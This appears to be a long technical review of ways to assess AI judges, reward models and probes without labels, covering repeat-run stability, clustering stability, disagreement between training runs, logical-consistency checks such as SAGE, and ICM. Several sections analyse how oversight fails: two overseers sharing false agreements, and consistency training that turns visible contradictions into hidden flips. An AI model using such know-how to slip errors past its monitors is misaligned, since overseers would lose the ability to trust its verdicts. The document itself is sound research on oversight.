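Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict removes random error but not systematic error. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of runs on each of 80 items and in 20% of runs on each of another 20. A single run is 76% accurate on average. A majority over many runs is almost perfectly stable but only 80% accurate, because it is wrong on the same 20 items every time.

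Stability also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A developer should therefore compare candidates at the same temperature. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most repeatable judge on a set of chatbot conversations gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

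### Repeatable scores that differ from people's

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compares two small AI judges with nine human raters. Each judge scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human raters scored the same responses.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | **97.3%** | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | **0.340** |
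| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | **18.6 points** |
| Average overestimate | 23.0 points | **9.5 points** |

A developer choosing by stability would keep LLaMA, the less accurate judge. The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them does not explain the result. LLaMA's scores for a response had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points across runs, about a hundredth of its average error. Nearly all of its error was the same in every run, so averaging more runs would not have helped.

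The study tested only two judges, so it offers only one comparison between stability and accuracy. If stability and accuracy were unrelated, the more stable judge would still be the less accurate one half the time. The difference in the judges' correlation with human judgments is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap (0.145 to 0.405 for LLaMA and 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen), although the intervals for average error do not. The ranking also varied by task, with Qwen's correlation much higher on maths and LLaMA's higher on instruction following. All the responses came from one weak model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The study is good evidence that a very stable judge can be inaccurate, but it cannot establish that stable judges tend to be less accurate.

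Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, all at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but ranked 18th on one benchmark for chance-corrected agreement with human labels. It also favoured answers in one position, which a developer can detect by swapping the answers but not by repeating the question. Some of the most accurate judges were also highly repeatable, so choosing unstable judges would be no better.

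### When the wrong number of clusters is stable

Much of the theory of stability under retraining comes from clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled points into groups. An analyst has to choose the number of groups, *k*, without knowing the right answer. A popular method is to cluster several samples of the data and keep the *k* whose results are most similar across samples. The reasoning is that if *k* is too large, the algorithm has to split a real group, and which group it splits will vary by chance from sample to sample.

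*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proves that this reasoning can fail when there is plenty of data. It studies algorithms that minimise an objective, such as *k*-means, which places *k* centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With large samples, stability depends on whether one arrangement of centres is better than all others, not on whether *k* is right. If one is, the algorithm finds it almost every time. If several tie for best because the data are symmetrical, the result keeps switching between them.

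In one of their examples, the points are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. If the analyst sets *k* = 3, one of these two groups must be split. An interval with a single centre has an average squared distance from its points to the centre of 4²/12 = 1.33, and splitting it in half reduces this to 2²/12 = 0.33.

| Centres | Interval split | Objective with 50% of points on the left | Objective with 49% on the left |
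|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 13, 15 | Right | 0.833 | **0.823** |
| 1, 3, 14 | Left | 0.833 | 0.843 |

When each interval holds half the points, the two arrangements tie, and the instability correctly indicates that *k* is wrong. When the left interval holds 49% of the points, splitting the right interval is slightly better. Chance often hides this difference in samples of 100 points but almost never in samples of 100,000, so with the larger samples the analyst gets the same three clusters each time, even though *k* is still wrong.

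von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, calls this interpretation "distressing" but argues that it is largely an artefact of assuming that the algorithm always finds the best arrangement. In practice, *k*-means starts from random centres and can get stuck. If the groups are well separated and the starting procedure puts at least one centre in each, the spare centre tends to stay in the group where it began. The results then vary between runs even with the 49% split, and stability correctly rejects *k* = 3. The proofs cover only simple cases, and when *k* is too small the results can be stable or unstable. Even so, von Luxburg is cautiously optimistic about the method for data with a few compact, well-separated groups.

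Retraining can expose some failures of probes trained without labels but may miss others. The accuracy of CCS probes on SNLI varied widely with the random starting point, so a developer who retrained them would see that the loss does not lead to a single answer. On COPA, the strongest direction tracked sentiment, and retraining might not reveal the problem. A method that solves for that direction exactly has no random starting point, so given enough similar data, it would probably find sentiment again.

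### Disagreement between training runs as an estimate of error

Instability can be much more informative for models trained on correct labels. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same labelled images, changing only the random seed, and counted how often the two versions disagreed on new images. If each version is wrong on a share ε of the images, the two could disagree on between 0 and 2ε of the images. They actually disagreed on close to ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images.

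Disagreement also correlated with test error across networks with different widths, depths and other settings. The rank correlation was generally above 0.85, but it fell to around 0.6 when the networks being compared were all trained with, or all without, artificially altered copies of the images. A developer could use disagreement to choose training settings without setting labels aside for testing.

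Jiang and colleagues explain the result through calibration. Imagine training many versions of a yes-or-no classifier and recording the share *q* that answer "yes" to each item. This ensemble is calibrated if, among the items with a given *q*, a share *q* really are "yes". Take the items where 80% of versions answer "yes":

- Two versions picked at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
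- On the 80% of items that really are "yes", 20% of versions are wrong. On the 20% that are "no", 80% are wrong. The average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Both quantities equal 2*q*(1 − *q*) for any *q*, so their averages over all items are equal too. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more than two classes and show that the gap between disagreement and error is never larger than their measure of calibration error. The same algebra applies to a single model that samples its answers from its own probabilities, so if a judge's probabilities were calibrated, the rate at which two runs disagree would equal its error rate. The LLaMA judge does not meet this condition, since it almost never changed a score and its scores were usually far from the human ones.

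Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its own vote shares were the true probabilities. Checking whether they are requires correct labels, and a developer who had those labels for the new data could measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when the new data resemble the training data.

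Kirsch and Gal used 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to test whether calibration stays constant. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from another source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement may remain useful for ranking even where calibration does not explain why. When Jiang and colleagues changed the type of image, disagreement roughly matched error for many combinations of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but not, for example, when pretrained networks learned from photographs and then classified sketches.

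The estimate fails for an overseer that learns the same wrong rule in every run. In the ten-answer example, judge C preferred the longer answer and was wrong on 40% of answers. If every version of a reward model had that same preference, the versions would never disagree and the estimated error would be zero.

### Stopping when predictions are steadiest

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, use stability to choose among snapshots from a single training run. Their method, Label Wave, is for training data in which some labels are wrong. A network tends to learn simple patterns first and fit the wrong labels later, so its accuracy on new data rises and then falls. Developers usually find the peak by holding back some labelled data, but this leaves less for training, and some of the held-back labels are wrong too. Label Wave does without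 them:

1. After each pass through the training data, count the items whose predicted label has changed since the previous pass.
2. Average this count over the last few passes to smooth out chance variation.
3. Keep the snapshot at the first low point, just before the average starts to rise.

The count falls while the network learns simple patterns. It rises when the network starts to fit the wrong labels, because this also disrupts its predictions on correctly labelled items. The count then falls again as the network memorises individual labels, including the wrong ones. A developer who waited for the predictions to settle permanently could therefore end up with a network that had memorised the mistakes.

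With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, Label Wave selected snapshots that were 81.6% accurate on average, against 81.8% for the best snapshot. Holding back 5% of the data for validation gave 80.3%, and holding back 30% gave 77.4%, partly because the network had less to learn from. Average regret stayed below one percentage point in the main tests, which covered several network designs, image and text data, noise rates from 10% to 80%, and real mistakes by human annotators.

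Label Wave assumes that fitting the wrong labels visibly disrupts the network's other predictions. Yuan and colleagues say the method does not apply when very few labels are wrong, or when other techniques prevent the disruption. The assumption could also fail when a student overfits to a weak supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's errors follow a simple rule, the student might learn that rule as early and as smoothly as the correct patterns.

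### What a stability test can reject

A stability test can only expose faults that depend on what the developer varies. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that repeating one prompt measures only the noise in generating the verdict. To find out whether verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded, a developer has to reword them. When Yagubyan did this without changing the meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

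Reliability statistics computed from a single run are no substitute for repeated runs. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists and computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the judge was wrong on 4.7% of items. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A developer could therefore mistake the effect of that variation for a difference in the judge's reliability.

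Repetition can expose random error, rewording can expose dependence on the prompt, and retraining can expose a shortage of data or an objective with several solutions. But a judge that is consistently too generous or prefers longer answers can pass all three tests, as can a probe that tracks the wrong feature. Stability is therefore more useful for rejecting candidates than for ranking them. If a task needs 90% accuracy from single verdicts, a developer can rule out a judge with a 15% flip rate, or take a majority over several runs and test the majority verdict instead. Ranking the remaining judges by stability could still discard the best one. In the ten-answer example, judge A was the least stable of the three and the most accurate.

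## Logical consistency of a judge's verdicts

In the ten-answer example, judge B marked both answers to question 1 as right. The answers contradict each other, so even without knowing the correct answer, a developer can tell that at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Each additional contradictory pair that a judge marks as right means at least one more wrong verdict, which is the argument for keeping the judge that contradicts itself least.

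However, a judge can get both answers wrong without contradicting itself, by accepting the false one and rejecting the true one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this a flip. When exactly one answer in each pair is correct, a contradiction contains one wrong verdict and a flip contains two. If a judge contradicts itself on a share *c* of the pairs and flips a share *f*, then

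error rate = *c*/2 + *f*

A developer can measure *c*, the share of verdict pairs that contradict each other, but not *f*, the share that are flips, with both verdicts wrong. Without labels, a flip looks the same as a pair of correct verdicts. Judge A has *c* = 0.4 and *f* = 0, for an error rate of 20%. Judge B has *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0, and judge C has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0.4, so each has an error rate of 40%. Ranking the judges by consistency correctly puts A above B but wrongly puts C first. The method works only if the judges that contradict themselves less don't have enough additional flips to cancel the advantage.

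### Contradictions in models that outperform people

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this kind of test for models whose answers people cannot grade. They look for inputs whose correct answers must obey a known rule, then check whether the model's answers obey it. One model they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Rotating a board that has no pawns cannot change who is winning, but in 0.09% of 200,000 positions it changed Leela's estimate by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

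GPT-4 contradicted itself more often when forecasting. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should sum to one, but GPT-4's sums were off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of the questions. On a harder check, based on Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities, the figure was 58.8%. Random variation between runs explained little of this. Fluri and colleagues found less than a fifth as many large differences when they repeated a question in the same words as when they paraphrased it.

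The number of contradictions a tester finds also depends on the search method. A search algorithm that adapted chess positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling. A developer comparing judges should therefore give all of them the same tests.

GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent when deciding whether to grant bail. In 5% of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it to someone with a worse criminal record. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the cases contained so few facts that the model could apply simple rules, which were consistent but not necessarily legally correct. They warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

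### Order swaps and rankings in SAGE

SAGE, the test suite that Feng and colleagues built for judges, applies the same idea to comparisons. The six answers to each of its 650 questions make 15 pairs. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and can declare a tie. From these 30 verdicts Feng and colleagues compute two scores:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped.
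- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

A made-up example with three answers, X, Y and Z, shows the difference. Three judges all prefer X to Y and Y to Z, whichever answer is shown first, but they differ in how they compare X with Z.

| Verdicts on X and Z | IPI | TOV |
|---|---|---|
| Judge F prefers whichever comes first | 1/3 | 1 |
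| Judge G prefers Z in both orders | 0 | 2 |
| Judge H prefers X in both orders | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the order in which each pair is presented reveals judge F's inconsistency but not judge G's. G's preferences form a cycle: X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Breaking the cycle requires changing both of G's verdicts on one pair, one for each presentation order. Judge H has a perfect score on both measures, but if the true ranking is Z, Y, X, all six of H's verdicts, two for each of the three pairs, are wrong.

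If the answers have a true ranking, a judge's TOV is the minimum number of verdicts it got wrong. SAGE has an easier set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a harder set, with six answers from the same model. On the harder set, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged a TOV of 4.08, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 8.87, which means at least 29.6% of its verdicts were wrong.

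Nearly all of TOV comes from verdicts that change when the order of the answers is swapped. Every pair with an unstable verdict needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. Gemini-2.5-Pro's IPI of 0.250 accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes per question, which leaves about a third of a change for cycles and other violations. The two scores therefore measure nearly the same thing.

Feng and colleagues' human annotators had an IPI of 0.332 on the harder set, worse than Gemini-2.5-Pro's. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figure measures how often people disagree with one another, while the model's measures how often its own verdicts conflict. One person judging both orders might have been much more consistent.

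### What a correlation of 0.8 is worth

Feng and colleagues tested whether consistent judges are accurate by comparing the scores of 13 judges with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks. On LLMBar's adversarial questions, which pair a correct answer with a wrong one designed to look attractive, the rank correlation with error rates was 0.80 for IPI and 0.79 for TOV. On questions from RewardBench 2, it was 0.89 and 0.88. They concluded that SAGE can stand in for a test of accuracy.

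The 13 judges ranged from Gemini-2.5-Pro to much weaker models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would probably rule out the weakest without running SAGE, and the correlation among the remaining judges is likely to be lower. Statisticians call this range restriction. Zhu uses it to explain why reliability statistics fall when the responses being scored vary less in quality. The standard formula is

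*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

where *r* is the correlation in the whole pool, *u* is the shortlist's standard deviation as a share of the pool's, and *r*′ is the correlation within the shortlist. As an illustration, suppose that *r* is 0.8 and the shortlist has 30% of the pool's spread. Then

*r*′ = 0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576) = 0.37

If consistency and accuracy both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, the more consistent of two judges is also the more accurate about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.37, this falls to 62%. These figures come from a formula, not from measurements of the SAGE judges. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, and it applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

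The SAGE results show that the choice between judges can be close. On the easier set, five of the 13 judges, including GPT-5-Chat, had an IPI between 0.143 and 0.164. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat, with an IPI of 0.126.

### Which contradictions matter

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that most order-swap failures are weak evidence of a judge's quality. When two texts are almost equally good, even a good judge's verdict is nearly random, and a mistake hardly affects the final ranking. Changing the verdict on two texts of very different quality is a more serious failure.

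They tested six judges on reading passages and student essays that people had already rated. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, they measured how well each kind of consistency predicted the match between the judge's ranking and the human one:

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Order-swap consistency, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Order-swap consistency, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
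| Order-swap consistency, furthest quarter of pairs | **0.90** |
| Violations of transitivity | −0.61 |

Only the correlation for the furthest pairs was statistically significant. With 12 data points, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so the 0.56 correlation is weak evidence either way. The overall figure can also be misleading. On the reading passages, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings matched the human one about equally well (0.68 and 0.69).

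Brocai and Becker used human ratings to find the pairs that were far apart in quality, but a developer without labels doesn't have these ratings. The developer could instead compare answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, as SAGE's easier set does, but would have to assume that the strong model's answers are better.

Violations of transitivity can be equally harmless. Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles. In most of the violations, the judges treated A and B as equal and B and C as equal but preferred A to C. A judge that misses small differences but detects their sum would produce this pattern.

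Other studies did find cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had judges compare 16 summaries of each of 100 documents. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples violated transitivity, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Sixteen summaries form 560 triples, so a single cycle is a minor failure. The paper recommends using cycles to find documents on which a judge is unreliable.

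Some evidence suggests that cycles also distinguish strong judges from weak ones. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo was consistently less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between judges' freedom from cycles and the reliability weight its statistical model learned for each judge. But the weight is itself an estimate, so this result does not show that judges with fewer cycles are more accurate.

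How well a judge's consistency predicts its accuracy can depend heavily on which rule is tested. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared ten rules of probability on forecasting questions whose outcomes later became known. The best predictor of accuracy was whether a forecaster's probability for "A and B" equalled its probability for A times its probability for B given A. Consistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on questions from prediction markets. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. A developer who doesn't have the outcomes for a new set of questions would not know which check to trust.

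### Mistakes that two overseers share

Developers often use a second overseer to catch the first one's mistakes, which fails when both make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement as the share of false claims that both overseers accept. If the overseers accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

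The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For example, if both overseers accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, false agreement is 4% + 4.8% = 8.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.2 would reduce it to 7.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.3 and lowering both error rates to 15% would reduce it to 6.1%, so a more accurate pair can be safer than a more diverse one.

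Measuring any of these quantities requires labels, but contradictions can provide a lower limit on false agreement without them. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both overseers accept both claims, both have accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the lower limit, called the consistency floor.

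In their example, two overseers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them. On 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the floor, which can be computed without labels, is 6%. On the other 4 pairs, at least one overseer rejected the true claim, so the verdicts alone do not prove a shared error.

No calculation on the same verdicts can certify more shared errors without a further assumption. Suppose both overseers accept only "larger". They share an error if that claim is false and are both right if it is true, but their verdicts are the same in either case. The same reasoning applies to every pair where at least one overseer does not accept both claims, so all of those pairs could be free of shared errors. It is also possible that every claim accepted by both overseers is false, so the verdicts put almost no upper limit on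 the number of shared errors.

#### Results for 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairing the models on five datasets gave 498 combinations. They used each model as an overseer in two ways, by reading its yes-or-no output and by training linear probes on its labeled activations. Mass-mean probes use the direction from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones, and logistic probes fit a standard linear classifier.

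False agreement averaged 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for mass-mean probes, with output thresholds set so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 versus 0.25).

The consistency floor certified 71% to 98% of the models' false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' bias towards "yes", which leads them to accept both claims in a pair. With the adjusted thresholds, the floor certified 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

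Choosing overseers from different model families helped very little:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest reduction in correlation lowers false agreement only slightly. The comparison is also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement for logistic probes was 8.4% in both columns, and the figures for mass-mean probes did not change. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family is a poor guide to which pair to choose. Similarly, keeping one judge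 per family in Kohli's panel did not increase the number of effective votes.

The floor shows that shared errors exist but does not locate the ones hidden by flips. One way to look for them is to take the claims that both probes accept and rank them by the less certain probe's confidence. In the least confident tenth, the researchers found that 23% of claims were shared errors, compared with 10% in a random sample. The ranking needs no new labels, but the probes were trained on labelled data.

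These guarantees depend on exactly one claim in each pair being true. A developer would have to generate the pairs, and if both claims in a pair were true, two overseers could accept both without making a mistake. In the study, only the pairs from the Geometry of Truth dataset were strict logical negations. The other pairs used their datasets' own labels, such as calling a film review positive or negative.

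### How training for consistency hides errors

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 pairs of complementary claims. It accepts both claims in 6 pairs and flips 4, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. It has made 6 + 8 = 14 mistakes in 200 verdicts. A developer then trains it never to accept both claims, so it has to reject one claim in each of the 6 pairs. If it picks at random, on average 3 pairs become correct and 3 become flips.

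| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 6 | 0 |
| Flips | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong verdicts | 14 of 200 | 14 of 200 |

The judge is no more accurate, but its errors no longer show up as contradictions. Training would make the judge more accurate if it usually rejected the false claim, and less accurate if it usually rejected the true one. The number of contradictions falls to zero in all three cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell which has happened.

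Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in their probes. They trained some probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers, and others on only one claim from each pair. The table gives the share of false agreement that the floor could certify.

| | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, one claim | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Mass-mean, both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
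| Logistic, one claim | 98% | 62% | 60% | 59% |
| Logistic, both claims | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |

Training on both claims reduced the certified share in seven of the eight comparisons. For mass-mean probes on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the share of false agreements in which both probes flipped rose from 50% to 73%. A low floor is therefore weaker evidence of safety for overseers trained this way. This does not necessarily mean that training made the probes less accurate, because these figures are shares of the remaining errors.

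Contradictions can also fall much faster than errors when a developer changes only how verdicts are combined. A common method asks a judge to compare two answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and takes the most probable. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the share of five-answer sets containing a transitivity violation by 71%, from 15.2% to 4.4%, but reduced the share of wrong verdicts by only 6%, from 19.6% to 18.4%. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, violations fell by a similar 68%, but wrong verdicts fell by about a quarter. The drop in violations therefore gave little indication of how much accuracy each model had gained.

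Making a judge more consistent on one rule may not make it more consistent on others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The share of questions with large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share with large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its own probabilities to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its consistency on other rules and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

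A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including negation and paraphrase. The confidence term in the CCS loss penalises this kind of empty consistency. Paleka and colleagues expect that a wide variety of checks would be harder to pass without a coherent picture of the world. They suggest drawing checks at random during training, or having a second model search for checks the forecaster will fail. Both would make it harder to learn a trick that satisfies one check, but a coherent false rule like judge C's could still pass.

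## Mutual predictability and peer prediction

Mutual predictability is how well some verdicts help to predict the rest. A logical rule connects only certain verdicts, but mutual predictability also uses weaker connections, where one answer makes another more or less likely without determining it.

One source's answers can help predict another's even when the two disagree. Suppose the right answer to a maths problem is 42, but the problem contains a trap that leads careless students to 36. Someone who reads a classmate's correct worked solution can spot the trap and guess that a careless student will say 36. An informed source can therefore help predict other people's mistakes, which a count of agreements would miss. The drawback is that a source can also be predictive when it is wrong. A judge that is wrong on every yes-or-no question never agrees with a perfect judge, but anyone who knows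 it is always wrong can reverse its verdicts to predict all of the perfect judge's.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use mutual predictability to label data without human help. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a set *D* of examples *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, usually "true" or "false", and gives the whole set a score:

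*U*(*D*) = α Σᵢ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*)

Here *P* is the probability that a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, gives to a label when the prompt contains the other examples and their labels. *I*(*D*) counts pairs of labels that break a logical rule, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, labelling every example "true" is a trivial solution, because each label is then easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules, the search almost always ended at this solution on one task but rarely on another.

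The number of possible labellings doubles with every example, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
3. If the new label breaks a rule, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest *U*.
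4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.

A change that lowers *U* by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when *T* is 10 and a 14% chance when *T* is 1. The search can therefore move away from a poor start while *T* is still high. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

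Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The tasks were to grade solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), grade answers to questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca).

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
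|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | |
| One human annotator per item | | | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| None (CCS probe, best layer and sign) | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

A fourth task was to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM was about 80% accurate, compared with 60% for human annotators.

It is less clear how much of this is due to mutual predictability. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) tested simpler methods on the same tasks. One of them, bootstrapping, labels some examples, puts them in the prompt to label more, and repeats. With logical rules enforced between rounds, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt full of correctly labelled ones. Even random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, so much of the gain comes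 from showing the model what the task looks like. These results make ICM's compute-intensive search look unnecessary, but mutual predictability may still be useful, since bootstrapping probably raises it as a side effect.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the correct labels. Its rule required two answers to receive the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels if they differed, so whoever wrote the rule had to know the correct labels. If the model recognised one obviously false answer, the rule could determine its labels for all the others. The 90.9% result is therefore weak evidence for an unsupervised method.

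When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. A developer without labels would not know to stop at the peak. When they also enlarged the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels gave about ten percentage points more accuracy, while most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing. They did not test ICM at that size.

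These experiments use the score to create labels. A developer could instead compute *U* for each candidate judge's verdicts and keep the judge with the highest *U*, but none of the experiments measures the regret from doing so.

### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to defeat their own method, ICM. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, built pairs of poems in which only one mentions the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. When the model had to say which poem in each pair was better, ICM did no better than guessing.

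Nothing in the prompt revealed the user's taste, so no unsupervised method could have found it except by luck. Labels based on the model's existing concept of a good poem can be just as predictable from one another as labels based on the user's taste. Mutual predictability can recover a concept only if the model already connects it with the task. The probe experiments with the professor's endorsement failed for a different reason, because the right concept was available but another was more salient. The failure on poems matters for developers with unusual standards, such as a company with an uncommon policy on what its chatbot may discuss.

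### Reward models trained on ICM labels

To see whether ICM works at production scale, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses. The responses were too long to fit in one prompt, so the researchers divided the data into groups, fine-tuned the model on all but one group, and had it relabel the remaining group. They then trained a reward model on the labels.

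The reward model averaged 79% accuracy on RewardBench. One trained on high-quality human labels for the same data averaged higher. On two hard parts of the test, where most reward models scored close to chance, it reached 66%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM did slightly better than human labels.

Wen and colleagues then trained two assistants, one against each Claude 4 Sonnet reward model. The two scored equally on average, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they show that a third overseer rated the two assistants equally overall, but they aren't direct evidence of what people would prefer.

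### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ *P*(*a*₁) + log₂ *P*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ *P*(*aₙ* | *a*₁, …, *aₙ*₋₁)

The coherence of a set of answers is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. An efficient code needs about −log₂ *P* bits for a message of probability *P*, so the most coherent set has the shortest description.

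ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose a model thinks there is a 90% chance that two claims are both false and a 10% chance that both are true. Each label is certain given the other, so both labellings have a perfect mutual predictability of 0. Coherence is −0.15 for "both false" and −3.32 for "both true". Description length therefore reflects how plausible the whole set was to begin with, which mutual predictability can miss. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues expect the two measures to nearly coincide when there are many weakly related examples.

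The theory's main result is about labelled data. If *N* randomly chosen answers have known labels, then with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on those answers differs from accuracy on all answers by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 23 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe, and 45 points for one that takes 200. A short description thus limits how misleading a test on labelled answers can be. Without labelled answers, the bound gives no information about accuracy.

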